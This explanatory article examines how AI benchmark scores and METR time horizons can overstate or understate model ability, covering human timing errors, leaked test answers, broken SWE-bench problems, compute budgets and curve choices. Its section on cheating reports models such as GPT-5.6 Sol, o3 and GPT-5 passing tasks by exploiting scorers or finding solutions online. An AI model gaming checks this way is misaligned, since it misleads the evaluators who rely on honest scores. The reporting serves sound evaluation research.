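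Witkin answers that the errors vary by task. Nobody can do a five-second task much faster than METR's engineers, but a specialist might do a ten-hour task in a fraction of the time. METR would then overstate the length of long tasks more than that of short ones, so true progress would be slower than the graph suggests.

A simple formula shows when each side is right. Suppose that a task's true length is

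true length = a·(measured length)^γ

where a and γ are constants. If γ is 1, every measured length is wrong by the same factor. If γ is below 1, METR overstates long tasks more than short ones. A model that succeeds half the time at a measured length h succeeds half the time at a true length of a·h^γ, so the same formula converts horizons. Now let the measured horizon start at h₀ and double every T months, so that after t months it is h₀·2^(t/T). The true horizon is then

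a·(h₀·2^(t/T))^γ = a·h₀^γ·2^(γt/T)

The constant a affects the level of the true horizon but not its doubling time. The true horizon doubles each time γt/T increases by 1, which takes T/γ months. If γ = 1, the doubling time is unchanged, as METR's defenders say. If γ = 0.8, a measured doubling time of 4 months corresponds to a true doubling time of 5 months.

The next table shows how large the errors would have to be if METR timed one-minute tasks correctly and measured a doubling time of 4 months.

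| True length of a task METR timed at 8 hours | γ | True doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 1 | 4 months | 8-fold |
| 2 hours 20 minutes | 0.8 | 5 months | 5.3-fold |
| 1 hour 36 minutes (5 times shorter) | 0.74 | 5.4 months | 4.6-fold |
| 27 minutes (18 times shorter) | 0.53 | 7.5 months | 3-fold |
| 3 minutes | 0.17 | 24 months | 1.4-fold |

Even if the highest ratio from the comparison with maintainers applied in full to eight-hour tasks and not at all to one-minute tasks, horizons would still triple every year. For the true doubling time to be two years, a job that took contractors eight hours would have to take the right person three minutes. The problems with the human times don't justify Witkin's claim, in the discussion of his article on Transformer's site, that the graph shouldn't change anyone's views at all. The true doubling time could plausibly be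 much longer than the measured one, but these problems could hardly make slow progress on these tasks look fast.

Some of the errors would also make progress look slower than it is. METR's staff watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Witkin cites this as evidence that the times are inflated, and the inflation falls mostly on short tasks, because five extra minutes double the length of a five-minute task but barely change that of a five-hour one. This pushes γ above 1. Discarding failed attempts has a similar effect. On the longest tasks, often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded, so METR probably understates the length of those tasks the most.

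The formula assumes that the error changes steadily over the whole range of task lengths. In METR's note, Kwa argues that such an error would not affect the doubling time much, because the longest tasks are about 10,000 times as long as the shortest. If METR overstated the length of the longest tasks by a factor of 2 and timed the shortest correctly, γ would be 1 − ln(2)/ln(10,000), or 0.92, and a doubling time of 4 months would become 4.3 months.

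An error that affects only the longest tasks could distort a recent trend more. Suppose METR's best measured horizon rises from one hour to 12 hours, and the first figure is right but the second is twice the true value. Over that shorter range γ is only 0.72, so a measured doubling time of 4 months becomes about 5.5 months. Kwa's colleague Tom Cunningham pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no human timings, so a consistent error in the estimates could have misled METR about how much progress sped up in 2025.

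METR suspects that its time estimates for its longest tasks are too high. A three-hour task mistakenly estimated at nine hours is counted among the longest, while a nine-hour task estimated at three hours is not, so the longest tasks include more overestimates than underestimates. METR calculates that correcting for this might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but it could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. The correction made little difference for models before Opus 4.5, so the error would mainly exaggerate the most recent growth.

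Timing people on even longer tasks is expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so Lee puts the cost of one attempt at a 160-hour task at $8,000 or more, assuming METR can find an experienced programmer who is free for a month. Newsroom America describes the lengths of the longest tasks in the November 2026 suite as estimates.

### The reanalysis of November 2026

In a reanalysis dated 29 November 2026, ErnestScribbler tested how much the weaknesses in the human times matter in METR's data. The reanalysis treated each task's length as uncertain and calculated how that uncertainty affects the horizons and the doubling time. It allowed for tasks with few successful attempts, for failed attempts, and for tasks where METR had only an estimate of the length. According to Nguyen and Fithian, tasks with only an estimate make up 29% of the larger suite.

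The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. For METR's trend since 2023, that would be at most 13 days, less than the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. The confidence intervals of individual horizons widened by 14%, much less than Witkin had expected. His concern about a shared bias is better founded. If METR's engineers as a group differed from typical engineers by as much as individual engineers differ from one another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. The true value of a horizon reported as five hours could then be a little over two hours, or eleven and a half.

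Taking failed attempts into account raised horizons substantially, by 28% to 47%, but the increase was similar for all models. Even if the weakest model gained 28% and the strongest 47%, the measured growth between them would increase by only a fifth of a doubling.

METR may have had stronger engineers on the harder tasks, which could bias the doubling time. A task that took an unusually good engineer eight hours might take a typical one 16. The long tasks would then be longer than METR estimates, γ would be above 1, and models would be improving faster than the graph shows. If the engineers on eight-hour tasks were twice as fast as those on one-minute tasks, γ would be about 1.11, and a measured doubling time of 4 months would really be 3.6 months. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias without data on who attempted which task, and has asked METR for that data.

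## Why a score can overstate or understate ability

A precise score can still misstate a model's ability. If a model has seen the answers, adding more questions from the same source will leave its score inflated. If it runs out of computing budget halfway through every long task, it will fail those tasks however often the testers repeat them. Confidence intervals don't account for these errors. Errors that grow from one generation of models to the next matter most for claims about the rate of progress.

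### Public solutions in METR's tasks

Contamination is the best-known reason a score can be too high, and it is part of Witkin's case against METR's graph. About 34% of all HCAST tasks have public solutions, and he thinks those solutions are almost certainly in the training data of frontier models. Of the 35 task families he could identify in the 2025 study, eleven had public solutions and another ten had public tasks but no public solutions.

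The share of tasks with public solutions is smaller in the January 2026 suite. METR counts public solutions for 28 of the 157 HCAST tasks, one of the 66 SWAA tasks and all five RE-Bench tasks. A public solution doesn't prove that a model learned it. When METR recalculated the horizons without these tasks, most changed by only 5% to 10%, and some rose. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell from about 12 hours to about 7, almost entirely because of the RE-Bench tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the model is particularly good at optimisation problems like these.

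If that explanation is wrong and memory accounts for the whole drop, the growth in time horizon since the first GPT-4 would shrink by about three quarters of a doubling, out of nearly eight doublings. But the gain from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would shrink from a factor of 2.3 to about 1.4. A leak of this size would hardly affect the long-run trend, but it could produce most of an apparent acceleration.

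Leaks also tend to make progress look faster, because newer models can have seen more of the tasks. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* points out that a model built before April 2024 cannot have trained on a task written that month. The contributor reran METR's analysis with only the HCAST tasks in the most private of four categories, and at first projected that models would not manage month-long tasks until 2039. But this filter had also removed the very short SWAA tasks, the only ones the earliest models could do. With the SWAA tasks restored, the projected date moved to mid-2030, about half a year later than with the full suite.

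One of the METR study's authors reported a similar check in the discussion below the post, with a doubling time of roughly eight months instead of seven. But only 32 of the original 170 tasks were fully private HCAST tasks. Using those alone, the 80% interval for when models will be able to do month-long tasks ran from early 2026 to mid-2047. The results on private tasks are consistent with METR's trend, but there were too few tasks to detect a moderate error in it.

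### Training on the kinds of task tested

A developer that knows what kinds of question a test contains can train a model to do well on it without having the answers. *How to game the METR plot* notes that METR published a description of every HCAST task, and that most of those taking people 1.5 to 3.5 hours were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning problems. A company could buy or generate large numbers of similar problems and train on them. The post doesn't accuse anyone of doing this to raise their scores on METR's graph, but companies have other reasons to want models that are good at such work, and OpenAI has openly aimed its Codex coding models at it. So even if nobody is gaming the graph, METR's tasks come from the areas where developers are trying hardest to improve their models.

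The post has weak evidence that training choices affected the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on nearly 60% of one-to-two-hour tasks but on none of the two-to-four-hour tasks. Most of the longer tasks were hacking contests, and the post attributes the failures to Anthropic avoiding training the model on hacking. There were only six of them, so this explanation is a guess.

One of the study's authors accepted part of the criticism, saying that the limited number and choice of tasks was near the top of his own list of problems. In his January 2026 note, published by METR, he added that any task a program can grade can also be used for training. To avoid overestimating real-world performance, testers would therefore have to build tasks more realistic than those the companies train on, which is hard. Another METR employee tested the post's claim that the logistic curve itself produces the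 exponential trend, and found the same trend using a crude straight line instead.

Unlike leaked test questions, practice on similar problems gives a model a real ability. A model trained on thousands of security puzzles can solve new ones, so its score accurately reflects its skill at them. But it is a mistake to treat that score as a measure of software work in general, and testing the model on new, secret puzzles would not reveal that mistake.

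### Cheating on the scorer

A model can also pass a task without doing the work, by exploiting a flaw in the scoring or finding the answer during the test. METR normally counts such runs as failures. In June 2026 the result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended almost entirely on this rule. METR (2026) caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* gives a 50% horizon of about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. R&D World reports that leaving those runs out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours because several of the long tasks then had no data. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust.

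The strict rule's figure of 11.3 hours may be too low, because when a model cheats on a task, we don't learn whether it could have done the task honestly.

Successful cheating had been much less common in earlier tests. In late 2025 CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched the records of its own evaluations for cheating. On 498 coding problems from SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's o4-mini passed five (about 1%) without properly fixing the fault, and o3 passed two after finding a later version of the code. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, only the newer models o3 and GPT-5 succeeded by finding solutions online, and GPT-5 did so more often. If better models are also better at cheating, undetected cheating will exaggerate the rate of progress as well as the level of ability.

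### What developers choose to report

Companies publish many of the scores people cite, and they choose which ones to publish. Suppose a company has ten versions of a model that would each average 80 on a 100-question test. If chance moves each version's result independently, typically by about 4 points, the best of the ten will score about 86 on average. If the company publishes only that score, it will overstate the model's ability by about 6 points.

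Outside testing reduces this problem but doesn't always remove it. OpenAI gave METR confidential information about GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post before publication. METR still published a result that was awkward for OpenAI, but readers can't know about results that a company declined to release.

Companies also choose when to stop reporting a benchmark. If they report each test while its scores are climbing and drop it when the scores flatten, the public sees one steep curve after another. In early 2026, OpenAI moved from a benchmark whose scores were flattening to one whose scores were climbing, although it had good reasons and published them.

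### SWE-bench Verified and its replacement

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of a bug and the code from before it was fixed, and it passes if its own fix satisfies tests it cannot see. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems and filtered out unfair ones. Scores climbed quickly at first, but the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports what its engineers found when they investigated the slowdown.

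Reviewers examined 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and judged 82 of them (59.4%) to be faulty. Some tests require a function name that the description never mentions, and others check for repairs to separate faults that the description leaves out. A programmer who did exactly what the description asked would fail these tests. If nobody could pass those 82 problems honestly, the highest honest score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the best result.

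The faulty problems also showed that benchmark material had leaked into training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems, worth 6.2 points, that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an option that wasn't clearly specified in the description, and the model's written reasoning referred to the later software release that introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the problems. For some of them, all three models reproduced the original fix or the wording of the description.

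OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark no longer reflect meaningful gains in real software development. The evidence supports this best for the last few points of improvement. OpenAI did not publish what share of the 500 problems each model had memorized, and it tested only recent models, so its audit doesn't show how much of the earlier gains came from leaks.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, a harder benchmark with 731 public problems. The best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI later withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents under human supervision found 200 broken problems and software engineers found 249. Based on these reviews, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the problems are broken.

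If models always failed the broken problems, no score could exceed about 70%, so the best model must have passed many of them. Some have tests so weak that an incomplete repair passes, the most common fault the engineers found. In other cases a model may have guessed the hidden requirement. At worst, the best model passed all 249 broken problems and none of those passes should count. Its score would then fall from 80.3% to 46.2%, still about twice the best score of eight months earlier. The faults make the current level of ability very uncertain, but they can't account for the whole rise in scores.

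### Small computing budgets

Testers usually limit how many tokens (word fragments) a model may read and write on a task. A model that reaches the limit fails, even if it was close to a solution. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of raising these limits. The team, based mainly at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), ran six models on five benchmarks and added earlier results from two cybersecurity tests, for a total of 12 models. The study allowed 5 million tokens per question on Humanity's Last Exam, while published evaluations typically allow about 64,000.

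Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, kept rising well beyond the usual amounts of computing. On HealthBench, which consists of medical questions, every model levelled off within the usual amount. AISI's *More compute, more capability* suggests that extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code. Another AISI study, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, found no plateau in performance as models used more computing on simulated network attacks.

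Small token budgets understate ability most on long tasks, which need more tokens. One of AISI's simulated attacks would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. Time horizons are therefore especially sensitive to the budget. On a set of shorter hacking tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' 80% time horizon from roughly two hours to 14 hours.

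The larger budget also made progress look faster, because newer models gained more from it. AISI found that the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. AISI had earlier estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months since late 2024 using the smaller budget. If the same ratio held over that period, the larger budget would give a doubling time of about 2.9 months, or about seventeenfold growth in a year instead of sixfold.

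McFadyen and colleagues also let models submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and in half of the main experiment's runs the model learned after each answer whether it was right. Many users could not provide this feedback. It made the most difference on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro, and all of the cybersecurity results depend on it. The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems, but scores rose with larger budgets on too many benchmarks for one small sample to explain.

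A score from a small budget accurately measures what a model can do within that budget, but understates the most the model can do. To measure a rate of progress, testers need to give old and new models the same budget, and preferably repeat the comparison at several budgets, because the measured rate depends on the budget they choose.

### Weak set-ups and outdated models

Testers can also hold a model back by leaving out tools, using a poor scaffold or switching off the reasoning mode, in which a model works through a problem before answering. Small losses compound, so nine choices that each preserve 90% of a score would together preserve only 39%. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) give an example in which nine successive downgrades reduce Claude Opus 4.6's score on SWE-bench Verified from 80.8% to 9.9%. The final figure is only illustrative, because they estimated six of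 the nine losses from other comparisons, and the three they took directly from published results also involve a switch to an older model.

Their main study, first published in May 2026, measures how far the models in academic papers lag behind the frontier. They searched the OpenAlex database for papers on language models from January 2022 to April 2026 and found 112,303 records. They then used a language model to screen the titles and abstracts, and identified 18,574 papers that tested named models on applied tasks in fields such as medicine, law, education and coding. For 12,668 of these, they could use the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare the best model in the paper with the best one publicly available when the tests took place.

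The median paper's best model was 10.45 ECI points behind the frontier, about a third more than the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Only 18% of the papers tested a model at or above the frontier, and the gap grew by about 4 points a year.

The estimated size of the gap depends heavily on when the tests took place, which most papers don't report. Where the date was missing, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed testing happened 180 days before publication. The median gap fell to 3.83 points if they assumed a full year and rose to 14.84 if they assumed the day of publication. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and could be scored, the median gap was 3.52 points. These papers may be more careful than most, but the difference is a reason to treat 10.45 as a rough figure. The existence of a gap is much more certain, since it appeared in every field and under every assumption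 about dates. The gap also grew overall under each of those assumptions.

Readers can easily miss the gap because an estimated 52.5% of the abstracts draw conclusions about AI in general instead of the models tested. Someone who reads in 2026 that "AI" fails at diagnosis may be reading about a small model from 2024. The audit did not repeat any of the experiments, so the newest models might fail too. Gringras and Salahshoor expected papers with negative conclusions to use models further behind the frontier than papers with positive ones, but they found no such difference. The literature is a poor guide to what current AI can do because the models tested are old, but there is no sign in these data that model age explains why some papers reach pessimistic conclusions and others don't.

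### Telling the two kinds of error apart

New private tasks are the most direct check for leaks, if testers also run an older model on them. Suppose a new model scores 80% on a public test and 65% on a private one. If a model trained before the public test appeared also drops by 15 points, the private tasks are probably harder. If the older model scores the same on both, leaked answers are a more likely explanation.

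The public and private sets also need the same mix of tasks. Opus 4.6's horizon is shorter without METR's public tasks. Leaks could explain the drop, but all five RE-Bench tasks were public, so removing the public tasks also removed a type of problem the model may be good at. Building a matching private set is expensive. METR spent more than $150,000 on human timings alone for its first study.

Reading transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a model did, can help show whether a score is too high or too low. CAISI found passes that models had not earned. The case study *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports refusals and faulty tools, which can make a model fail tasks it might otherwise have completed. OpenAI used failed attempts to find broken problems in SWE-Bench Pro. CAISI recommends searching transcripts with AI tools because there are far too many for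 people to read, but its own tool may have missed some cheating.

The best evidence on how a computing budget affects a score is a curve of scores at increasing limits. If the score is still rising at the highest limit, it is a minimum for what the model can do. If the curve has flattened, the model may have reached its limit, or something else in the set-up may be holding it back, such as a cap on the number of steps. McFadyen and colleagues therefore want testers to publish these other restrictions with the curve.

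Few papers disclose enough for such checks. Gringras and Salahshoor found that 18.4% of the papers whose full text they could examine gave a test date. Among those that tested a model with a reasoning mode, 21.2% specified whether it was on. They could check 3,052 papers for every relevant setting, including prompts, tools and scaffolding, and 36 of those papers reported them all.

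## What a step on the scale means

If testers have ruled out leaked answers and given every model the same tools and computing budget, the scores show which model is better. They may still not show how much better, because a score depends on which questions the designers chose and how many points they gave for each.

### The same answers, two different trends

Three models from successive years take a hypothetical test with 60 easy questions, 30 medium ones and 10 hard ones. One grader gives a point for every right answer. Another averages the percentages of right answers in the three groups, so that the easy questions don't dominate the result.

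| Model | Easy (of 60) | Medium (of 30) | Hard (of 10) | Score, all questions equal | Score, all groups equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 30 | 3 | 0 | 33 | 20 |
| January 2025 | 54 | 9 | 0 | 63 | 40 |
| January 2026 | 57 | 21 | 6 | 84 | 75 |

Two graders marked the same answers but scored them by different rules, both reasonable. Under the first rule, models gained 30 points in the first year and 21 in the second, so progress slowed, while under the second they gained 20 and then 35, so it sped up. METR also has to choose a rule, and its square-root weighting is a compromise between counting every task equally and counting every family of tasks equally.

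The two graders agree on the ranking because each new model did at least as well as the previous one in every group. If the 2026 model had done worse than the previous one on easy questions and better on hard ones, even the ranking could have depended on the weights.

To show that progress sped up, we need a scale on which equal steps mean equal improvements, not just a ranking. To show that one model is twice as capable as another, we also need a true zero. The invented scores have neither. The 2026 model's score is 2.5 times the 2024 model's under the first rule and almost four times under the second.

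### Human time as a natural unit

METR tries to avoid arbitrary points by measuring a time horizon. An hour is the same length on every test, and zero hours means no time at all. The measure still depends on a few conventions, such as averaging people's times with the geometric mean. METR estimates that ordinary averages would be about 25% higher, which would hardly change how fast horizons grow.

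Hours measure the length of tasks, and converting them into amounts of ability requires a further assumption. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon rose from about five hours to about 12. If every extra hour is an equal improvement, that one update was a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. If we instead treat each doubling as an equal improvement, the update was worth a little over one doubling, compared with about 13 between GPT-2 and Opus 4.5. The second reading is far more plausible, and METR uses it in its graph, but we can't confirm it from the hours alone.

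Neither reading gives the practical value of a longer horizon. METR warns that doubling the horizon doesn't double the share of work a model can take over. Even if people have to step in half as often, the remaining failures will probably be more complicated and take longer to fix. The unit also becomes vague for very long horizons. A three-year horizon could mean that a model can replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or someone who works alone throughout. METR's tasks involve no back-and-forth with a person, so results on them can't distinguish between the two.

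### Why some doublings are easier than others

METR's logistic curve assumes that each doubling of task length makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption in October 2026 on METR's 228 tasks and 26 models. They started from a version of the curve in which all models have the same slope, because METR (2026) had found that this version made the best predictions for task families left out of the fitting. Then they replaced the logarithm of human time with a flexible function of it:

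logit(p) = α − β·f(log₂(t))

As before, p is the probability of success and t is the human time. Each model has its own ability α, while β and f are the same for all models. The function f converts the time a task takes people into its difficulty for AI models. It is a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, and it never decreases. METR had also tried flexible curves, but fitted a separate one to each model. Nguyen and Fithian think this is why those curves did no better than the simpler version.

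The fitted function is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. In that stretch, tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for models. A model therefore needs only a small improvement to raise its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes, but a much larger one to raise it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Suppose, for illustration, that difficulty rises by 1 unit per doubling of task length outside the flat stretch and by 0.2 units within it. A tenfold increase is 3.3 doublings, so going from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes 3.3 units of extra ability, while going from 3 minutes to 30 takes less than 0.7. Small errors in a model's estimated ability also matter more in the flat stretch, where they can move its horizon by many minutes. For some models in that stretch, Nguyen and Fithian's new horizons fall outside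 METR's published 95% intervals.

One possible cause is the time people spent on instructions and submitting answers, which inflated METR's timings of short tasks. Some tasks timed at 5 to 15 minutes may involve little more real work than a task of 2 or 3 minutes.

Nguyen and Fithian's second model uses item-response theory to estimate a separate difficulty for each task. It also accounts for how repeated runs of one language model on one task tend to end the same way. In METR's data, 83% of sets of runs were all successes or all failures, while the shared-slope curve predicts about 60% if runs are independent. Both new models predicted results on unseen task families better than that curve did on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from language models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest language models, the three methods give nearly the same curves, so the reanalysis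 hardly changes the estimates for them.

It doesn't dispute the exponential trend either. Nguyen and Fithian plotted the models' abilities without converting them into hours. After rescaling, the abilities matched the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than they matched the horizons from Nguyen and Fithian's own second model. METR's graph is therefore a good record of ability on these tasks, even where the minutes on its axis are misleading. Any speed-up on the graph would probably appear in the abilities too, so the flat stretch is unlikely to explain it.

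The line may not stay straight beyond 30 hours, the length of the longest of the 228 tasks. If tasks of one to four weeks are about equally hard for models, a modest improvement could take the horizon from one week to four. If difficulty rises steeply over that range, horizons could stall while models keep improving. The horizon reported in November 2026, about a working week, is already beyond 30 hours, in the range Nguyen and Fithian could not examine.

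### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines benchmarks

To cover more kinds of task, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses a scale that isn't in units of human time. Its method comes from Ho and colleagues, who analysed 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They modelled each score with an S-shaped curve, score = σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. They estimated all these values together, choosing the ones that brought the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. The approach is similar to item-response theory, except that it treats a whole benchmark as one question with a score between 0% and 100%.

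The scale can link different benchmarks because some models have been tested on more than one. Suppose model A has scores on benchmarks 1 and 2, and model B has scores on benchmarks 2 and 3. Their scores on benchmark 2 show which model is more capable, and B's score on benchmark 3 then shows how hard that benchmark is compared with the others. With enough of these overlaps, the method can compare models that have no benchmark in common. It can also compare GPT-2 with today's models, which no single benchmark can do because GPT-2 would score zero on any benchmark hard enough for a new model.

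A benchmark's slope determines how much its scores change when a model improves by a given amount. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML (unusual machine-learning tasks) and ARC-AGI (abstract puzzles). A model that rises from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, but from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. The same improvement therefore looks more than twice as large on ARC-AGI as on WeirdML.

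The index also predicts results it wasn't built from. When Ho and colleagues used it to predict the logarithms of METR's horizons, they got an R² of 0.85. The median R² for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data to compare was 0.62. This is good evidence that the index and METR's horizons both reflect something broader than skill at one test, though they may share some faults, such as a bias towards tasks that a program can grade.

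### What the index loses in meaning

An ECI of 150 means little by itself. Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. In the original paper, the same models had capabilities of about 1.8 and 2.65. So GPT-5 isn't 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, just as 23°C isn't 15% hotter than 20°C.

According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. In the formula behind the scores, equal steps in capability multiply the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor. Ten points multiply the odds by about 2.2 on WeirdML and about 8 on ARC-AGI, wherever the model starts. But this equality comes from assuming that every benchmark follows one particular form of S-shaped curve. A different curve could fit the scores about as well while stretching some parts of the scale and shrinking others.

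The choice of benchmarks matters too, as it did for the two graders. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence on the index, even though the models' answers would not change.

Models with the same score can also have different strengths. In Epoch AI's data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5 nano, at particular reasoning settings, both have an ECI of 139.2. But on OTIS Mock AIME, a practice exam for a mathematics competition, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 58% and GPT-5 nano scored 74%. Ho and colleagues found similar specialisation by company. Claude models tended to do better than their capability predicted on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. The index may therefore rank two models with similar scores in the wrong order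 for a particular job.

The index's roughly linear rise and the time horizon's exponential growth can describe the same progress in different units. Epoch AI found that, when the index was launched, about 5 points corresponded to one doubling of the horizon. At that rate, the rise of 14 points a year that Epoch AI reports since September 2024 would mean a doubling about every 4.3 months. "AI is improving exponentially" therefore has a clear meaning for the length of tasks but not for capability in general.

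### The sixfold gain in efficiency

Ho and colleagues also used their scale to estimate how fast training methods are improving. The result is in a more natural unit: how much less computing power it takes each year to train a model of a given capability. They assumed that

C = k·ln(F) + b

where F is the computing power used in training, k is how much capability extra computing adds, and b is the quality of the training methods. To find k, they compared larger and smaller models within three generations of Meta's LLaMA family, because models of the same generation had been trained in the same way. The average was 0.168, so doubling the computing power adds about 0.12 units of capability.

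Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 units a year. Getting the same gain from computing power alone would take roughly six times as much of it (exp(0.297 / 0.168)), or about 2.5 doublings. So each year, training an equally capable model takes about a sixth of the computing power it took the year before. The arbitrary units of capability don't affect this result, because rescaling C would change k and b by the same factor.

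The sixfold figure is very uncertain, with a range from no improvement to a factor of 50. Most of the uncertainty comes from k, which is based on only 12 models. The LLaMA 2 models alone give a factor of 4 and the LLaMA 3.1 models a factor of 20. The formula also assumes that better methods save the same proportion of computing power for small and large models, which Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test. Their estimate supports the view that methods have improved quickly, but it is too imprecise to distinguish a threefold yearly gain from a tenfold one.

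### Ord's half-life proposal

In METR's success curves, a model that can do an 8-hour task may fail at a 16-hour one, even though the longer task may seem to be just two 8-hour tasks in a row. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that a model has a constant chance of failing in each minute of work, counted in the time a person would take. The 50% horizon is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive atom. A model with a 50% chance of completing an 8-hour task would have a 25% chance of completing a 16-hour one.

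Under this rule, doubling a task's length squares the probability of success, and the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. Ord found that the rule fitted METR's data roughly as well as the logistic curve, with one adjustable number per model instead of two. He took this as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of smaller ones and that models rarely recover from a mistake.

Other explanations also fit. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, a reply to Ord's proposal, treats a task as an opponent whose strength is measured by its length, on a scale related to the Elo ratings used in chess. In the simplest version, a model with a 5-hour horizon has 5-to-10 odds of completing a 10-hour task, or a one in three chance. This version puts the 80% horizon at a quarter of the 50% horizon, closer to the ratios METR found, and doesn't require the task to be a chain of steps.

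Hamilton (2026) then fitted a Weibull curve, which allows the failure rate to change as the task goes on:

p = exp(−(t/λ)^κ)

The number λ sets the time scale. If κ is 1, the failure rate is constant, as in Ord's proposal. If κ is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates of κ were below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. In February 2026, Ord accepted this analysis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and gave up the constant rate.

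The choice of curve matters most for very reliable work and very long tasks. The next table shows what each curve, with a typical slope, implies for a model with a 50% horizon of 5 hours.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 20-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 97 minutes | 4 minutes | 6% |
| METR's logistic curve (β = 0.6) | 60 minutes | 90 seconds | 23% |
| Weibull curve (κ = 0.6) | 45 minutes | 16 seconds | 20% |

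On the curves fitted to METR's data, Ord reports an even larger gap, with the Weibull 99% horizon a twentieth as long as the logistic one. The data don't show which curve is right, since Hamilton found that the Weibull fitted better for seven models and the logistic for another seven. He estimates that telling the curves apart would take more than 10,000 tasks if the failure rate on easy tasks is around 0.01%. Any claim about how long a model can work with 99% reliability therefore depends mainly on the choice of curve.

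### Why the curve doesn't show what happens within a task

Hamilton and Ord attribute the falling failure rate to how models work through a task. But METR's curve compares different tasks, and some are harder than others of the same length. Suppose a model's failure rate is constant during every task, but at every length, half the tasks have a half-life of 8 hours and the other half have a half-life of 1 hour. The model succeeds on 71% of one-hour tasks, so a single constant rate for the whole set would predict about 6% success at eight hours. It actually succeeds on 25%, with nearly all the successes coming from the easier half. The failure rate therefore seems to fall across the set, even though it is constant within each task.

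Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that if the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it is for most models in METR's study, the same logistic curve can arise from failure rates that fall, stay constant or rise within each task. Testing more tasks of the same kind would make the curve more precise but wouldn't show which of these patterns produced it.

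Running each task several times can help, because it shows how much tasks differ. In the example, the chance that two runs of the same one-hour task both succeed is about 55%, the same as the chance that a single run succeeds on a two-hour task. Zhao showed that a constant failure rate produces this match. If the failure rate rises during a task, two successes at one hour are as likely as one success on a task shorter than two hours, and if the rate falls, the equivalent task is longer than two hours.

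When Zhao applied this test to METR's data, no model showed clear evidence of a falling rate. When the test used runs from separate batches, it pointed to a rising rate for all five frontier models in the older data and for three of five in the newer data. This result is fragile, since it disappeared for all ten frontier models in the newer data when the test used only tasks that people had been timed on.

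The test also assumes that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao checked a similar assumption with chains of simple arithmetic, in which each step uses the previous answer. In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. Models also did worse on the same steps in a longer task in three further experiments, one of which used a model from another company. Much of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the instructions.

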